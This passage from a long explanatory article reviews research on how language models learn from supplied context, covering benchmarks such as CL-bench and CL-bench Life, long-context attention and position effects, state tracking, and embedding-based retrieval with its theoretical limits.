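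It is also unclear how well people would do, because Dou and colleagues set no human baseline. The experts who wrote the material would be biased subjects, and other people might lack the background to follow it. As one option, they suggest giving novices the same material and equal time to study it. People might also score far below 100%, since the maintainers in METR's review turned down many human changes that their own projects had already merged.

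### Ignoring the text and misusing it

Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 ignored relevant context in 55.3% of its failed answers and misused it in 61.5%. An answer can contain both errors, and at least one in six of these did. About a third also broke formatting instructions. Refusals were rare, at 1.4%. When models did refuse, the stated reason was usually missing information that the context in fact contained.

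Models with higher scores tended to ignore the context in a smaller share of their failures. The share in which a model misapplied the context hardly varied, ranging from 60% to 66% across all ten models. But a stronger model's remaining failures come from a harder set of tasks, so it may still be better at applying the context.

More reasoning helped a little. GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks at a high reasoning setting, which lets the model write out more intermediate steps before answering, and 21.2% at a low one. Moonshot's Kimi K2 gained more, 5.7 points, while GPT-5.2 did no better or did worse on several types of task. Extra reasoning made more difference with long contexts than with short ones.

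### Requirements that the request leaves out

The drone operator did not ask for airspace clearance, but the answer failed without it. Zhong and colleagues found that such requirements make up much of CL-bench. Their example is a request to log the anomalies in a stream of events. A 40,000-token context explains how to recognise an anomaly and requires the log to contain the exact label `Sequence_Gap_Warning` if a reserved event number is missing. A model that detects the missing number but leaves out the label fails.

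Zhong and colleagues call the label a *specification* and the missing number *content*. A criterion tests content if the result depends on what the answer asserts, and specification if it depends on whether the answer follows a local rule about form, procedure, checks or required actions. GPT-5.1 and a separate rule-based program sorted all the criteria, and the researchers kept a classification only where the two agreed. They classified 55.4% of the criteria as specification, 22.6% as content and 22% as ambiguous.

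Graders of a benchmark with strict criteria may enforce requirements that nobody could have known about, as OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro. Zhong and colleagues traced 95.5% of the specification items to the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements. Another 4.1% came with too little text to judge, and only 0.4%, or 70 items, were impossible to derive. Even if each of those 70 belonged to a different task, they would affect fewer than 4% of the tasks. But a model could infer only 23.3% of the specification items from the request alone. For the rest, it had to read the context and recognise that a rule there applied.

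Overlooked specifications are a common reason for failure on CL-bench, largely because the benchmark contains so many specification items. GPT-5.1 met 76.7% of these items and 73.4% of the content items, so it was slightly less likely to fail a given specification item than a given content item. Zhong and colleagues treat the specifications as a key bottleneck, which is a stronger claim than their figures support.

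They also tried twelve existing methods for improving answers. Several retrieve or reorganise passages from the context, while others have the model criticise its draft or write a checklist for grading it. None did much better than giving GPT-5.1 the whole context, which solved 22.55% of the tasks. Ten did worse, and the twelve scores ranged from 19% to 23.3%.

This result is not surprising for the retrieval methods, because the whole context already fits in the context window. Selecting parts of it adds no information and can remove a rule that the request does not mention. A company's archive is too large for the window, so a model would need retrieval to use it, but CL-bench does not test this case. The result is more informative about self-criticism. A model that reviews its own answer without first working out what the context requires will often miss the same requirements again.

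### Making notes before answering

Zhong and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 read the task and context and list the requirements its answer had to meet before answering. The model drafted an answer using this list, checked the draft against each item and corrected its mistakes. It had no access to the benchmark's criteria for the task. The method raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.55% to 28.14%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%, and that of Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, from 14.1% to 19.4%.

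Several variations show which steps matter for GPT-5.1. The model solved 26.1% of the tasks with the list but no checking or repair, and 24.3% with checking and repair but no list. A list from a different task reduced the score to 19.8%, so the gain does not come merely from a longer prompt. Writing the list after the first draft helped much less, and the score was 23.7%. The draft already had a structure by then, and Zhong and colleagues think later repairs could not reliably undo it.

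Part of the gain may come from learning what such criteria usually look like, because the prompts included example lists from other context-learning tasks. Without the examples, the full method still scored 26.7%, so most of the improvement remained. The method also requires four calls to the model instead of one, but other methods that used a similar amount of computation scored lower.

For 83% of the criteria that GPT-5.1 still failed, the model had written a matching requirement on its own list and then did not fulfil it. The main obstacle was now following the rules rather than finding them. In the drone task, this would be like listing the airspace request and still leaving it out of the flight plan.

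In *From Context to Skills* (April 2026), Si, Zhao and colleagues tried a more elaborate form of preparation. They had models turn each context into *skills*, short written notes on its rules and procedures, and put these notes before every task that used the context, alongside the original text. Simply asking a model to read the context and write such notes added about one percentage point.

The model gained more from practice. One copy of the model invents five tasks about the context, with grading criteria, and a second copy attempts them using its current notes. A judge grades the attempts. Other copies then study the failures, revise the notes, and change the first copy's instructions so that its next tasks are harder. After five rounds, the system tests every version of the notes on a mix of hard and easy practice tasks and keeps the best. No person supplies answers or corrections,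 and the model's weights stay the same.

| Model | No notes | Notes from one reading | Notes after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 22.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 19.1% | 21.4% |

The gain from practice is consistent with Polanyi's point that a driving manual is not enough without practice. But more practice did not always raise scores. GPT-4.1 scored 15.9% with the notes from the first round and 14.7% with those from the fifth. Si and colleagues attribute the drop to increasingly extreme practice tasks, which shifted the notes from ordinary cases toward odd ones.

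They also swapped notes between models. With notes written by GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 solved 16.1% of the tasks, about the same as with its own notes and well below the 21.1% that GPT-5.1 solved without notes. A better summary of the domain did not make up for the weaker model's difficulty in applying it. This agrees with Zhong and colleagues' finding that a model can list requirements and then break them.

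GPT-5.1 both judged the practice tasks and graded the benchmark, so the notes may reflect some of its preferences as a grader as well as knowledge of the domain. GPT-5.1 still failed more than 70% of the tasks after either kind of preparation.

### Chats, notes and revisions

CL-bench contexts are tidier than most project records. An expert has gathered the relevant material and usually written it as a manual, a set of rules or a table of data. A team's knowledge is spread over messages and drafts, some of them out of date. *CL-bench Life* (Dou, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) introduces a companion test with 405 tasks on this kind of material. One third involve conversations, another third notes and revision histories, and the rest records of activity such as bank statements and exercise logs.

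As in the original benchmark, the context contains everything the model needs, and an answer must meet every criterion. GPT-5.4, the best of ten models, solved 19.3% of the tasks with the context and 1.7% without it. The average across the ten models, with the context, was 13.8%. Notes and revisions were the hardest category, with an average of 12% and a best score of 16.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

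The notes come from sources such as diaries, to-do lists, saved messages and edited documents. To use them, a model has to combine fragments written at different times and work out which version is still current. In one task, a cyclist's archive contains trip plans, ride logs, weather problems and maintenance notes. The model has to identify what went wrong on earlier trips, then write and justify a checklist for the next one. Using a project's history requires similar work.

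In this test, models misused context far more often than they ignored it. *CL-bench Life* counted context as ignored if a necessary fact never appeared in the answer, and as misused if the model drew on the material but misread it or failed to connect its parts. Across the ten models, 76% to 84% of failed answers misused the context, while 35% to 45% ignored part of it.

GPT-5.4 had to use four months of bank statements to find the recurring expense that did most to prevent a woman from saving. It correctly identified her spending at convenience stores, but it also counted cash withdrawals from machines in those stores. The criteria allowed for totals that included the withdrawals, but all its monthly totals were wrong on that basis too.

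In group chats, models also often confused people's roles or credited a statement to the wrong person. In one workplace channel, Alice had set up the channel and written its rules, but Clara made the final decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook Alice for the senior figure and Clara for her subordinate. Teams often don't write down who makes the final decisions because every member already knows, so the model had to infer it from the conversation.

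Long contexts do not explain these results, since GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on achieved its highest score, 23.1%, on contexts of more than 32,000 tokens. Repeated attempts helped, but in a sample of 50 tasks, the chance that at least one attempt succeeded rose slowly after the eighth, and models often failed when they retried a task they had already solved.

Strict scoring again hides much partial success. GPT-5.4 met at least 60% of the criteria on about 77% of the tasks. The models ranked much the same whether the pass mark was 60% or 100%. The choice of grader seems to matter little, since GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on at least 93% of judgments. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.71 and 0.77 (1 is perfect agreement).

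It is harder to judge how closely the material resembles real life. The annotators used private, public and newly written sources, and the team withheld the details of the process because of unspecified policy restrictions. The scores also can't be compared directly with those on CL-bench, because the tasks and most of the models differ.

### Scores since February

The models in the February study are several generations old, but later reported scores are not much higher. Si and colleagues reported 19.2% for Kimi K2.5 in April, compared with 17.6% for Kimi K2 in the original study. That month, Tencent Hunyuan's page for the benchmark still listed GPT-5.1 as the best model. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed MiniMax M3 at 20.5% on its *CL-bench* page in June 2026. These figures predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so they do not show how well the strongest models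 now learn from context.

A different test, Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, does include both. It measures how well agents prepare tax work from clients' records, including issues the clients may have overlooked. An attempt passes if it scores at least 95% on the grading criteria, a slightly more lenient threshold than CL-bench's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 9.6%. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was 4.8%.

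Recent models can therefore still score very low when experts grade detailed work against a long list of requirements. But tax is a field models know from training, and the agents had to investigate the records themselves, so a failure could come from a document the agent never opened, a gap in its knowledge of tax, or a rule it read but did not follow. Measuring progress in context learning would require running the same models on CL-bench with and without its contexts.

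## Does a longer context window solve the problem?

If a whole project fits in the context window, nobody has to choose which parts to include. In the payment example, a search for the function's name misses the thread about the March incident, but a model that receives all of the shop's code and messages has that thread. It could also notice connections that nobody would have thought to search for. If windows keep growing and models use them well, the only project context missing will be what nobody wrote down.

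Windows are already large enough for small projects. LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's model, of which the input can fill 922,000. Claude Fable 5 has a window of a million, according to Agentpedia. A line of code takes very roughly ten tokens, so about 90,000 lines fit in GPT-6 Astra's input, probably more than the shop's payment program contains. But the open-source projects in METR's first trial of AI tools averaged 1.1 million lines. That is roughly 11 million tokens, about twelve times Astra's input limit, without counting messages or earlier versions.

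Reading everything is also expensive. Astra's input price is $10 per million tokens, so a full window costs about $9. An agent sends its context again at every step. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, as little as $1 per million tokens for Astra, but 50 steps with a full window would still cost over $50.

Even then, the model has to find one thread among 900,000 tokens and apply it. Scores on CL-bench fell as contexts got longer, but the longer contexts may also have been harder. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers have to add text without changing the problem.

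### How attention spreads over a long text

Most language models use a mechanism called *attention* to carry information from one part of the context to another. A model represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the list in a series of layers. Each layer has many attention *heads* working in parallel. For each token, a head goes through four steps:

1. It computes three new lists from the token's numbers, called the *query*, the *key* and the *value*.
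2. It compares the query with the key of every token so far, by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. After scaling, each total is a *score* for how relevant that token is.
3. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token with score *s* gets the weight *e*ˢ divided by the sum of the same expression for all the tokens.
4. It averages the values of all the tokens using these weights. The result goes into the token's updated numbers.

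Because the attention weights add up to 1, every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points higher than each of *n* irrelevant ones, which all score the same. Its weight is then *e*¹⁰/(*e*¹⁰ + *n*). With 1,000 irrelevant tokens it gets about 96% of the weight, with 100,000 it gets 18%, and with a million it gets 2%. The rest of the average comes from irrelevant text.

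Real models can avoid much of this dilution. The weight depends exponentially on the score, so a lead of about 17 points instead of 10 would restore the 96% at a million tokens, and training can produce heads that give leads this large. A model also has many heads in many layers, and it can be enough for one head to locate the right passage, since later layers can pass the information on. Irrelevant tokens also vary in score. Most may score far lower than in the example, but a passage that closely resembles the right one can take a large share of the weight even in a short text.

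*CypherTurn* (2026) describes two newer designs that don't attend to the whole input. In DeepSeek's sparse attention, each token attends to a limited number of earlier tokens, which also reduces the computation needed for long inputs. The other design alternates ordinary attention layers with layers that attend only to the last 128 tokens. Sparse attention limits dilution, but it brings back a selection problem inside the model, because a token the mechanism leaves out contributes nothing.

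How well a model uses a long context window depends on its training as well as its design. The developers of the open model Apertus extended its window by training it on long texts, then taught it to follow instructions using short ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the second stage made retrieval from long inputs collapse, and that more training on long texts restored it. A stated window size therefore guarantees only that the model accepts inputs of that length.

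### Position and wording

The best-known early finding, from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023), is that models retrieved information less reliably from the middle of a long context than from its ends. This limited the value of pasting in a whole project, since nearly all of it would be in the middle.

Developers at the time often tested long contexts by hiding a sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text and asking about it. The question usually shared words with the needle, so a model could succeed by matching them. The benchmark NoLiMa (2025), short for "no literal matching", removes this clue. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make the connection even though the sentence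 is surrounded by other text. The March thread poses the same difficulty, because it never names the code it explains.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for two small open models from Alibaba. The table compares their scores on NoLiMa with those on a question-answering task from RULER, an older benchmark in which the model must find the right document among many.

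| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

Both models lost about ten points on RULER. On NoLiMa, one lost more than half its score and the other nearly all of it. They already missed most of the NoLiMa questions at 4,000 tokens, so the indirect wording was hard for them even in a fairly short text. Part of the problem is how they handle position. A method that adjusts the position encoding for each question raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 36.7% to 56.5% at the shortest length and from 17.2% to 29.1% at the longest, without giving the model any new information. But these are small models, and the leading ones may do far better.

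*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extended NoLiMa to inputs of up to a million characters, or about 250,000 tokens, and required models to cite the sentence that supports their answer. The citations help show whether a model failed to find the sentence or found it and drew the wrong conclusion. The study attributes the failures mainly to models not finding the evidence.

### When the model has found the evidence

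Finding the evidence isn't always enough, though. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened short problems by putting irrelevant essays between the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end. The problems came from standard tests of school mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and from a simple task of adding up three of 50 listed numbers. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word.

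Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, as many as in the short version, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. On the addition task, its accuracy fell by 59 percentage points within the first 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by only eight points.

To see whether the essays were distracting the model, Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell, though usually by less. They then *masked* the filler, so the attention heads gave it no weight. The model now attended to the same tokens as in the short version, and only the distance between evidence and question differed. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy dropped from 97% to 47% on addition, from 86.1% to 66.5% on mathematics, and from 57.3% to 7.3% on programming.

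Dilution cannot explain these losses, because masked tokens receive no attention weight. Du and colleagues suspect that the models were trained too little on distant positions. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% when the researchers put the evidence right before the question and 30,000 blank spaces before both, so the distance between evidence and question cannot fully explain the losses either.

The larger commercial models of the time lost less performance, though the researchers could test them only with blank spaces. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points, and Gemini 2.0 did better on mathematics with the spaces than without. Claude appears to have lost 67.6 points on general knowledge, but its results are doubtful because the published table gives it identical figures for addition and programming, which is almost certainly a copying error.

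One simple remedy is to have the model recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a fresh context that contains only the recitation and the question. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral 7B, another small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7% on mathematics. GPT-4o gained up to four points on RULER. The method requires the model to recite everything it needs, and Du and colleagues report that open models did worse with it on RULER because they missed some of the evidence. Someone with the whole payment archive in a window could try this method, but the model would first have to recognise that the March thread was relevant.

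### What has improved since 2025

Developers used to publish results on different versions of these tests, which made their models hard to compare. Mai and Attia (2025) ran 11 models on the same five tasks in *HELM Long Context*, with 100 inputs per task and a limit of 128,000 words per input. GPT-4.1 came first with an average of 0.588 out of 1. It correctly answered 97% of multiple-choice questions about novels, but only 70% of questions that required combining facts from several documents. Llama 4 Scout averaged 0.469, although its window of 10 million tokens was ten times as large as GPT-4.1's. The average means little because one of the five scores measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and even good summaries score low on that.

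The most striking result was on a task called MRCR, where the best score was 0.256. The model gets a long conversation in which the user asks for the same thing several times, such as a riddle about cars, and then has to reproduce one of the answers, such as the sixth riddle. The task requires no outside knowledge, only the ability to tell similar passages apart and keep count.

Later models have largely overcome this weakness. On a version with eight identical requests and a million tokens of input, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, GPT-5.4 36.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 78.3%, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 91.5% and 73.8%. In a piece also titled *GPT‑6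 Astra* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long contexts. The 100% score means the model had no blind spot in the middle of those inputs, at least on this kind of task.

Tasks that require several linked steps still get harder as the input gets longer. In GraphWalks, the input is a long list of links between points, and the model has to report which points can be reached from a given start in a certain number of steps. Each step depends on links scattered through the text. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Dependencies in a program have a similar structure, since a change in one file can affect a second file through a third.

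If length does harm, removing irrelevant text from long inputs should help. Arjmandi (2026) tested this in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*. Earlier studies often cut the middle of the input, which usually removes the answer as well. Arjmandi kept every relevant sentence and cut only filler, until a quarter of the text was left. On BABILong, which hides simple facts about people and objects in passages from books, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 20% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 33% to 43%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 hardly changed, at around 73% and 95%.

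The detailed results suggest that filler text hurt Opus 4.7, although Arjmandi concludes that the stronger models had no room to improve. On questions that combine two facts, Opus 4.7 scored 90% without filler and between 35% and 40% with 32,000 tokens of text. Cutting three quarters of that text left the score at 35%, so the remaining 8,000 tokens or so may have been enough to cause the drop. Each of these figures rests on only 20 questions. The Claude models also had just 256 tokens for their answers, while GPT-5.5 had 2,048 and could use some of them to reason.

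### Keeping track of changes

A project's history contains a lot of outdated information, so to use it, a model has to work out the current situation. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) calls this *state tracking* and distinguishes it from recall, where the answer appears somewhere in the text. The paper tested 30 models with inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

In one task, the model reads a set of code files followed by a long series of changes, then has to write out a few lines as they stand at the end. In another, balls lie under cups on 100 tables, the text lists thousands of swaps, and the model has to answer a question about one table. Each step is easy, and a patient person with pen and paper could get everything right, but one missed swap can make the answer wrong.

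The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had near-perfect recall at 512,000 tokens. But on the cups task and two similar ones, they often did no better than a simple guess, such as assuming that nothing had changed since the start. Across the wider group of models, some scores fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

LEAPS also tests whether models can infer a pattern from many examples, such as how a particular chess player tends to move. Scores sometimes rose with moderately longer inputs but declined with even longer ones, although more examples should make the pattern easier to infer. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B found that the answer in two examples was the last number in a list, applied that rule to the new case and ignored the rest of the input. Learning a team's habits from its past decisions requires the same skill, and a newcomer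 who generalised from the first two decisions she read would make similar mistakes.

These results probably understate what a working agent can do. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the state-tracking tasks with code, and allowed most reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens to think. Some models used the whole allowance writing out swaps one at a time, but a larger allowance did not help much. An agent that needs the current version of a file can open it, but it has no such shortcut for a decision that a team made in a chat, revised by email and reversed in a meeting note. The study also predates any results for GPT-6 Astra on these tasks.

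### Searching a long text with code

If reading everything at once causes the problem, a model could leave the text outside its context and examine it piece by piece. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built a system that does this in *Recursive Language Models*. The system stores the input in a programming environment and initially tells the model only how long the text is, how it begins and how to access it. The model then writes code to search the text, print extracts or split it into parts. The code can also call a second model on each part, for example to classify every message in an archive, and save the results. Only a short extract of any printed output returns to the main model's context. The main model repeats this cycle until it has an answer.

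Zhang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5 mini for the calls. The table compares this system with GPT-5 reading the input directly and with OpenCode, a coding agent that was given the input in a file. Costs are averages per task.

| Task | Input in tokens | GPT-5 alone | OpenCode with a file | Recursive model | Cost, alone | Cost, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
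| Questions about a code repository | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24% | 64% | 62% | $0.13 | $0.11 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0% | 94% | 91.3% | none | $0.99 |
| Classifying and counting entries in a list | 131,000 | 44% | 52% | 56% | $0.14 | $0.43 |
| Finding all pairs of entries that fit a description | 32,000 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 58% | $0.16 | $0.33 |

GPT-5's window held 272,000 tokens, so the 1,000 documents did not fit, and neither did some of the repositories. Its low scores on the first two tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well it reads. OpenCode did slightly better than the recursive model on both, which suggests that the gain came from keeping the text outside the context and searching it. On the last task, the recursive model scored 43.9% even without calls to a second model, and 58% with them. The input fits easily into GPT-5's window, but the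 answer depends on comparing nearly every entry with every other, and a program can work through all the pairs without missing any.

The system's typical run cost less than having GPT-5 read the input directly, but a few runs in which the model struggled were expensive enough to raise the average. Some runs were also slow because the calls ran one after another. Letting the second model write code and make its own calls raised GPT-5's score on the pairs task to 76%, but Qwen3-Coder, a weaker programmer, did worse. On the repository questions, Qwen3-Coder scored 66% with no calls and 44% with three levels of them, because its coding errors carried over from one level to the next. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the experiments with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that extra levels led to redundant calls, badly formatted answers, long delays and much higher token use.

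This approach would make it affordable to read the shop's whole archive. Zhang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 mini could read 6 to 11 million tokens for $1.50 to $2.75. A program could give it every thread and prompt it to look for anything relevant to how the shop charges customers. This would find the March incident even though the function's name doesn't appear in that thread. But the main model would have to decide to run that program. If it searched for the function's name, found nothing and concluded that the check was redundant, it would have no reason to look further.

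## Why is it hard to choose relevant context automatically?

The shop's archive holds many thousands of documents, and search software often has to choose among them before anyone has worked out what the job involves.

### How search systems choose

*Keyword search* looks for documents that contain the words of a query. The simplest tool is `grep`, a command that prints every line matching a word or pattern, without ranking them. BM25, a standard ranking formula, scores a document higher the more often it contains the query's words, and gives rare words more weight than common ones. Both need little computation, but they miss relevant documents that use different words from the query.

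*Embedding search* tries to match meanings instead. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, describe how it works on a code repository:

1. Software splits each file into passages.
2. An *embedding model*, trained to give similar texts similar numbers, turns each passage into a *vector*, a list of typically several hundred to a few thousand numbers. The software stores these vectors in an index.
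3. When a query arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too.
4. The software compares the query's vector with those in the index and returns the *k* passages whose vectors are most similar.

The usual measure is *cosine similarity*. For a query *q* and a passage *d*, each with *n* numbers, it is

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

where |*q*| is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Cursor, which makes the code editor of that name, gives an example of what this can do. Asked where a program handles authentication, its search can find the file `middleware/session.ts`, in which the word "authentication" never appears. But splitting files can cut a function in half, and a large project contains many passages that sound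 alike.

A *reranker* is a slower model that reads the query and a passage together and scores how well they match. An embedding model can't compare them directly because it has to process each passage before the query is available. Since a reranker has to process every candidate again for each query, systems usually apply it only to a shortlist from an earlier search, so it can't recover documents that search left out. *DecisionRank* (2026), for example, reranks the top 100 results.

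Software can also follow links, such as those from a function to the functions it calls, or from a line of code to the change that introduced it. Following them requires exact names, which Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues point out a similarity search can only approximate. *RepoNav* (2026) argues that current tools give agents little help with this. Search tools return flat lists of snippets, while command-line tools return raw output from which the agent must work out the project's structure.

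In *agentic search*, an agent uses these methods as tools and can base each query on the results of the last. In some coding agents, a second copy of the model searches in its own context and returns only a summary, which keeps the raw output out of the main context. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues explain in *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) that keyword and embedding search combine well because they often find different relevant documents. The search tool in *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) can pick out candidates with an exact pattern and rank them with an embedding model.

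### The March thread comes third

Suppose an embedding model describes each document with only three numbers, which measure how much the document concerns charging customers, tidying code and system failures. (The numbers in a real embedding don't have such clear labels.) The manager's request to simplify the payment code gets the vector (3, 4, 0), and the archive holds four documents.

| Document | Vector | Sum of products | Cosine similarity |
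|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to the payment program | (4, 3, 0) | 24 | 0.96 |
| Advice on simplifying old code | (0, 5, 0) | 20 | 0.80 |
| Thread about the March incident | (3, 0, 4) | 9 | 0.36 |
| Report on a website outage | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 |

All the vectors have length 5, so each cosine is the sum of products divided by 25. With *k* = 2, the model receives the guide and the advice but not the thread, and a reranker applied to those two results could not add it.

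Setting *k* to 3 would fix this toy case, but a real archive may hold hundreds of pages about payments or tidying code that all outrank the thread. The thread's low score is accurate, because it has little in common with the request. A query about failures in charging customers, with the vector (4, 0, 3), would rank the thread first at 0.96, well ahead of the guide at 0.64, but someone would have to think of making that query.

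### Similar documents and useful ones

*BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for cases where a useful document does not resemble the question. Its nearly 1,400 questions come from Stack Exchange forums, programming exercises and mathematics competitions. The right document for a mathematics problem may be a solved problem about something else that uses the same theorem, while for a forum question it is a web page that a good answer links to. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes how annotators then made the search harder by using Google to find pages on the same topic that don't help answer the question, and adding them to the collection.

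The benchmark's measure, nDCG@10, rewards a system for placing relevant documents near the top of its first ten results:

nDCG@10 = (1/*I*) × Σ *g*ᵣ / log₂(*r* + 1), summed over the ranks *r* = 1 to 10

Here *g*ᵣ is the relevance of the document at rank *r*, and *I* is the same sum for the best possible order. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. If the only relevant document comes third, the score is 1/log₂ 4, or 50 out of 100. The search for the March thread would therefore score 50, even though a model that is given only the first two results would not receive the thread.

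On the BRIGHT benchmark in 2024, the keyword search method BM25 scored 14.5. An embedding model that then led a general ranking with 59.0 scored only 18.3, and the best embedding model on its own reached 22.5. Scores rose when a language model first reasoned about the question and the search used that reasoning as its query. Keyword search works much better once someone has worked out which words a useful document would contain. With GPT-4's reasoning, BM25 reached 27.0, ahead of every embedding model tested at the time.

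Systems have improved a lot since then. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025) reported a best score of about 46 at the end of August 2025. By December, the best score was 63.4, according to the page for infly's *inf-retriever-v1-pro*. The system with that score rewrites each question as a concise query before an embedding search. On a version of the benchmark with long documents, the whole system scored 54.6, and its retriever alone scored 30.5. The system was still in first place in March 2026, when NVIDIA's *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) reported that the company's own search agent was second, with 50.9.

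Rewriting doesn't always help. When NVIDIA tried infly's rewriter on a benchmark of visually rich business documents, the score dropped slightly, from 64.4 to 62.3. Embedding models alone have also gained less on BRIGHT. One that NVIDIA built for questions like BRIGHT's scores 38.3 without an agent. *Learning When to Think* (October 2026) compared a range of retrievers, and the best one that used no reasoning at search time scored 28.9. Most of the progress on BRIGHT has come from reasoning about the question before or during the search, and much less from better measures of similarity.

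### What one vector per document can express

Embedding search also has a mathematical limit. Each document has one fixed vector, and every query selects its results by comparison with those same vectors. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) examines how many different sets of results this allows.

Take *n* documents whose vectors each have *d* numbers and length 1. Say that a query, also of length 1, *picks out* a set of *k* documents if each of them scores at least 2γ higher than every document outside the set. The margin γ (gamma) leaves room for noise. Weller and colleagues proved that if some query exists for every possible set of *k* documents, then

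C(*n*, *k*) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, and so *d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *n*.

The proof bounds the number of queries that fit into the space. Any two different sets of *k* documents each contain a document that the other lacks. The query for each set must score that set's document at least 2γ above the other's. This is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore never overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In *d* dimensions, volume grows with the *d*-th power of the radius, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ small ones.

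With γ = 0.1, a collection of a million documents needs vectors of at least 12 numbers for queries to be able to pick out any two documents, 425 for any 100, and 3,296 for any 1,000. Most large-scale search systems use vectors of fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest research models use about 4,096. The theorem therefore constrains searches that have to return long, arbitrary lists, but it rules out very little for searches that need only two documents.

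These are lower bounds, and the task is harder in practice. Weller and colleagues had a computer adjust the vectors directly, without any text, until every pair of documents had a query that retrieved it. They extended the trend from small cases and estimated that vectors of 1,024 numbers could handle every pair from about 4 million documents. Most company archives are small enough for such vectors, even by this stricter estimate.

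Real embedding models do far worse. To test them, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a set of 50,000 short documents that each list what an invented person likes. Its 1,000 questions all have the form "Who likes X?", and each has two correct documents. The correct documents all come from the same group of 46, and the questions cover almost all of the 1,035 possible pairs. The leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. Even when they searched only those 46 documents, they could not find all the correct ones in their top 20.

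These models seem to fail because something in the way they turn text into vectors makes arbitrary pairings hard for them. The theorem doesn't explain the failure, because vectors of 12 numbers were enough for the 46 documents when the computer adjusted them directly, and the models' vectors have hundreds or thousands. Unfamiliar material doesn't explain it either, because training a model on similar questions raised its recall in the top ten from almost nothing to only 2.8%.

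Other methods did well on LIMIT, but under conditions that other searches don't always meet. BM25 was nearly perfect because the question and document share a word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every answer right when given the 46 documents and all the questions at once, but giving a large model a whole archive for every query would be expensive.

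Work on the duplicate check also calls for an unusual combination, a piece of code and a thread about a bank. We don't know whether an embedding model could represent that combination, because the theorem does not identify which ones will fail. The theorem also doesn't cover systems that use several vectors per document or users who can tolerate a few wrong results.

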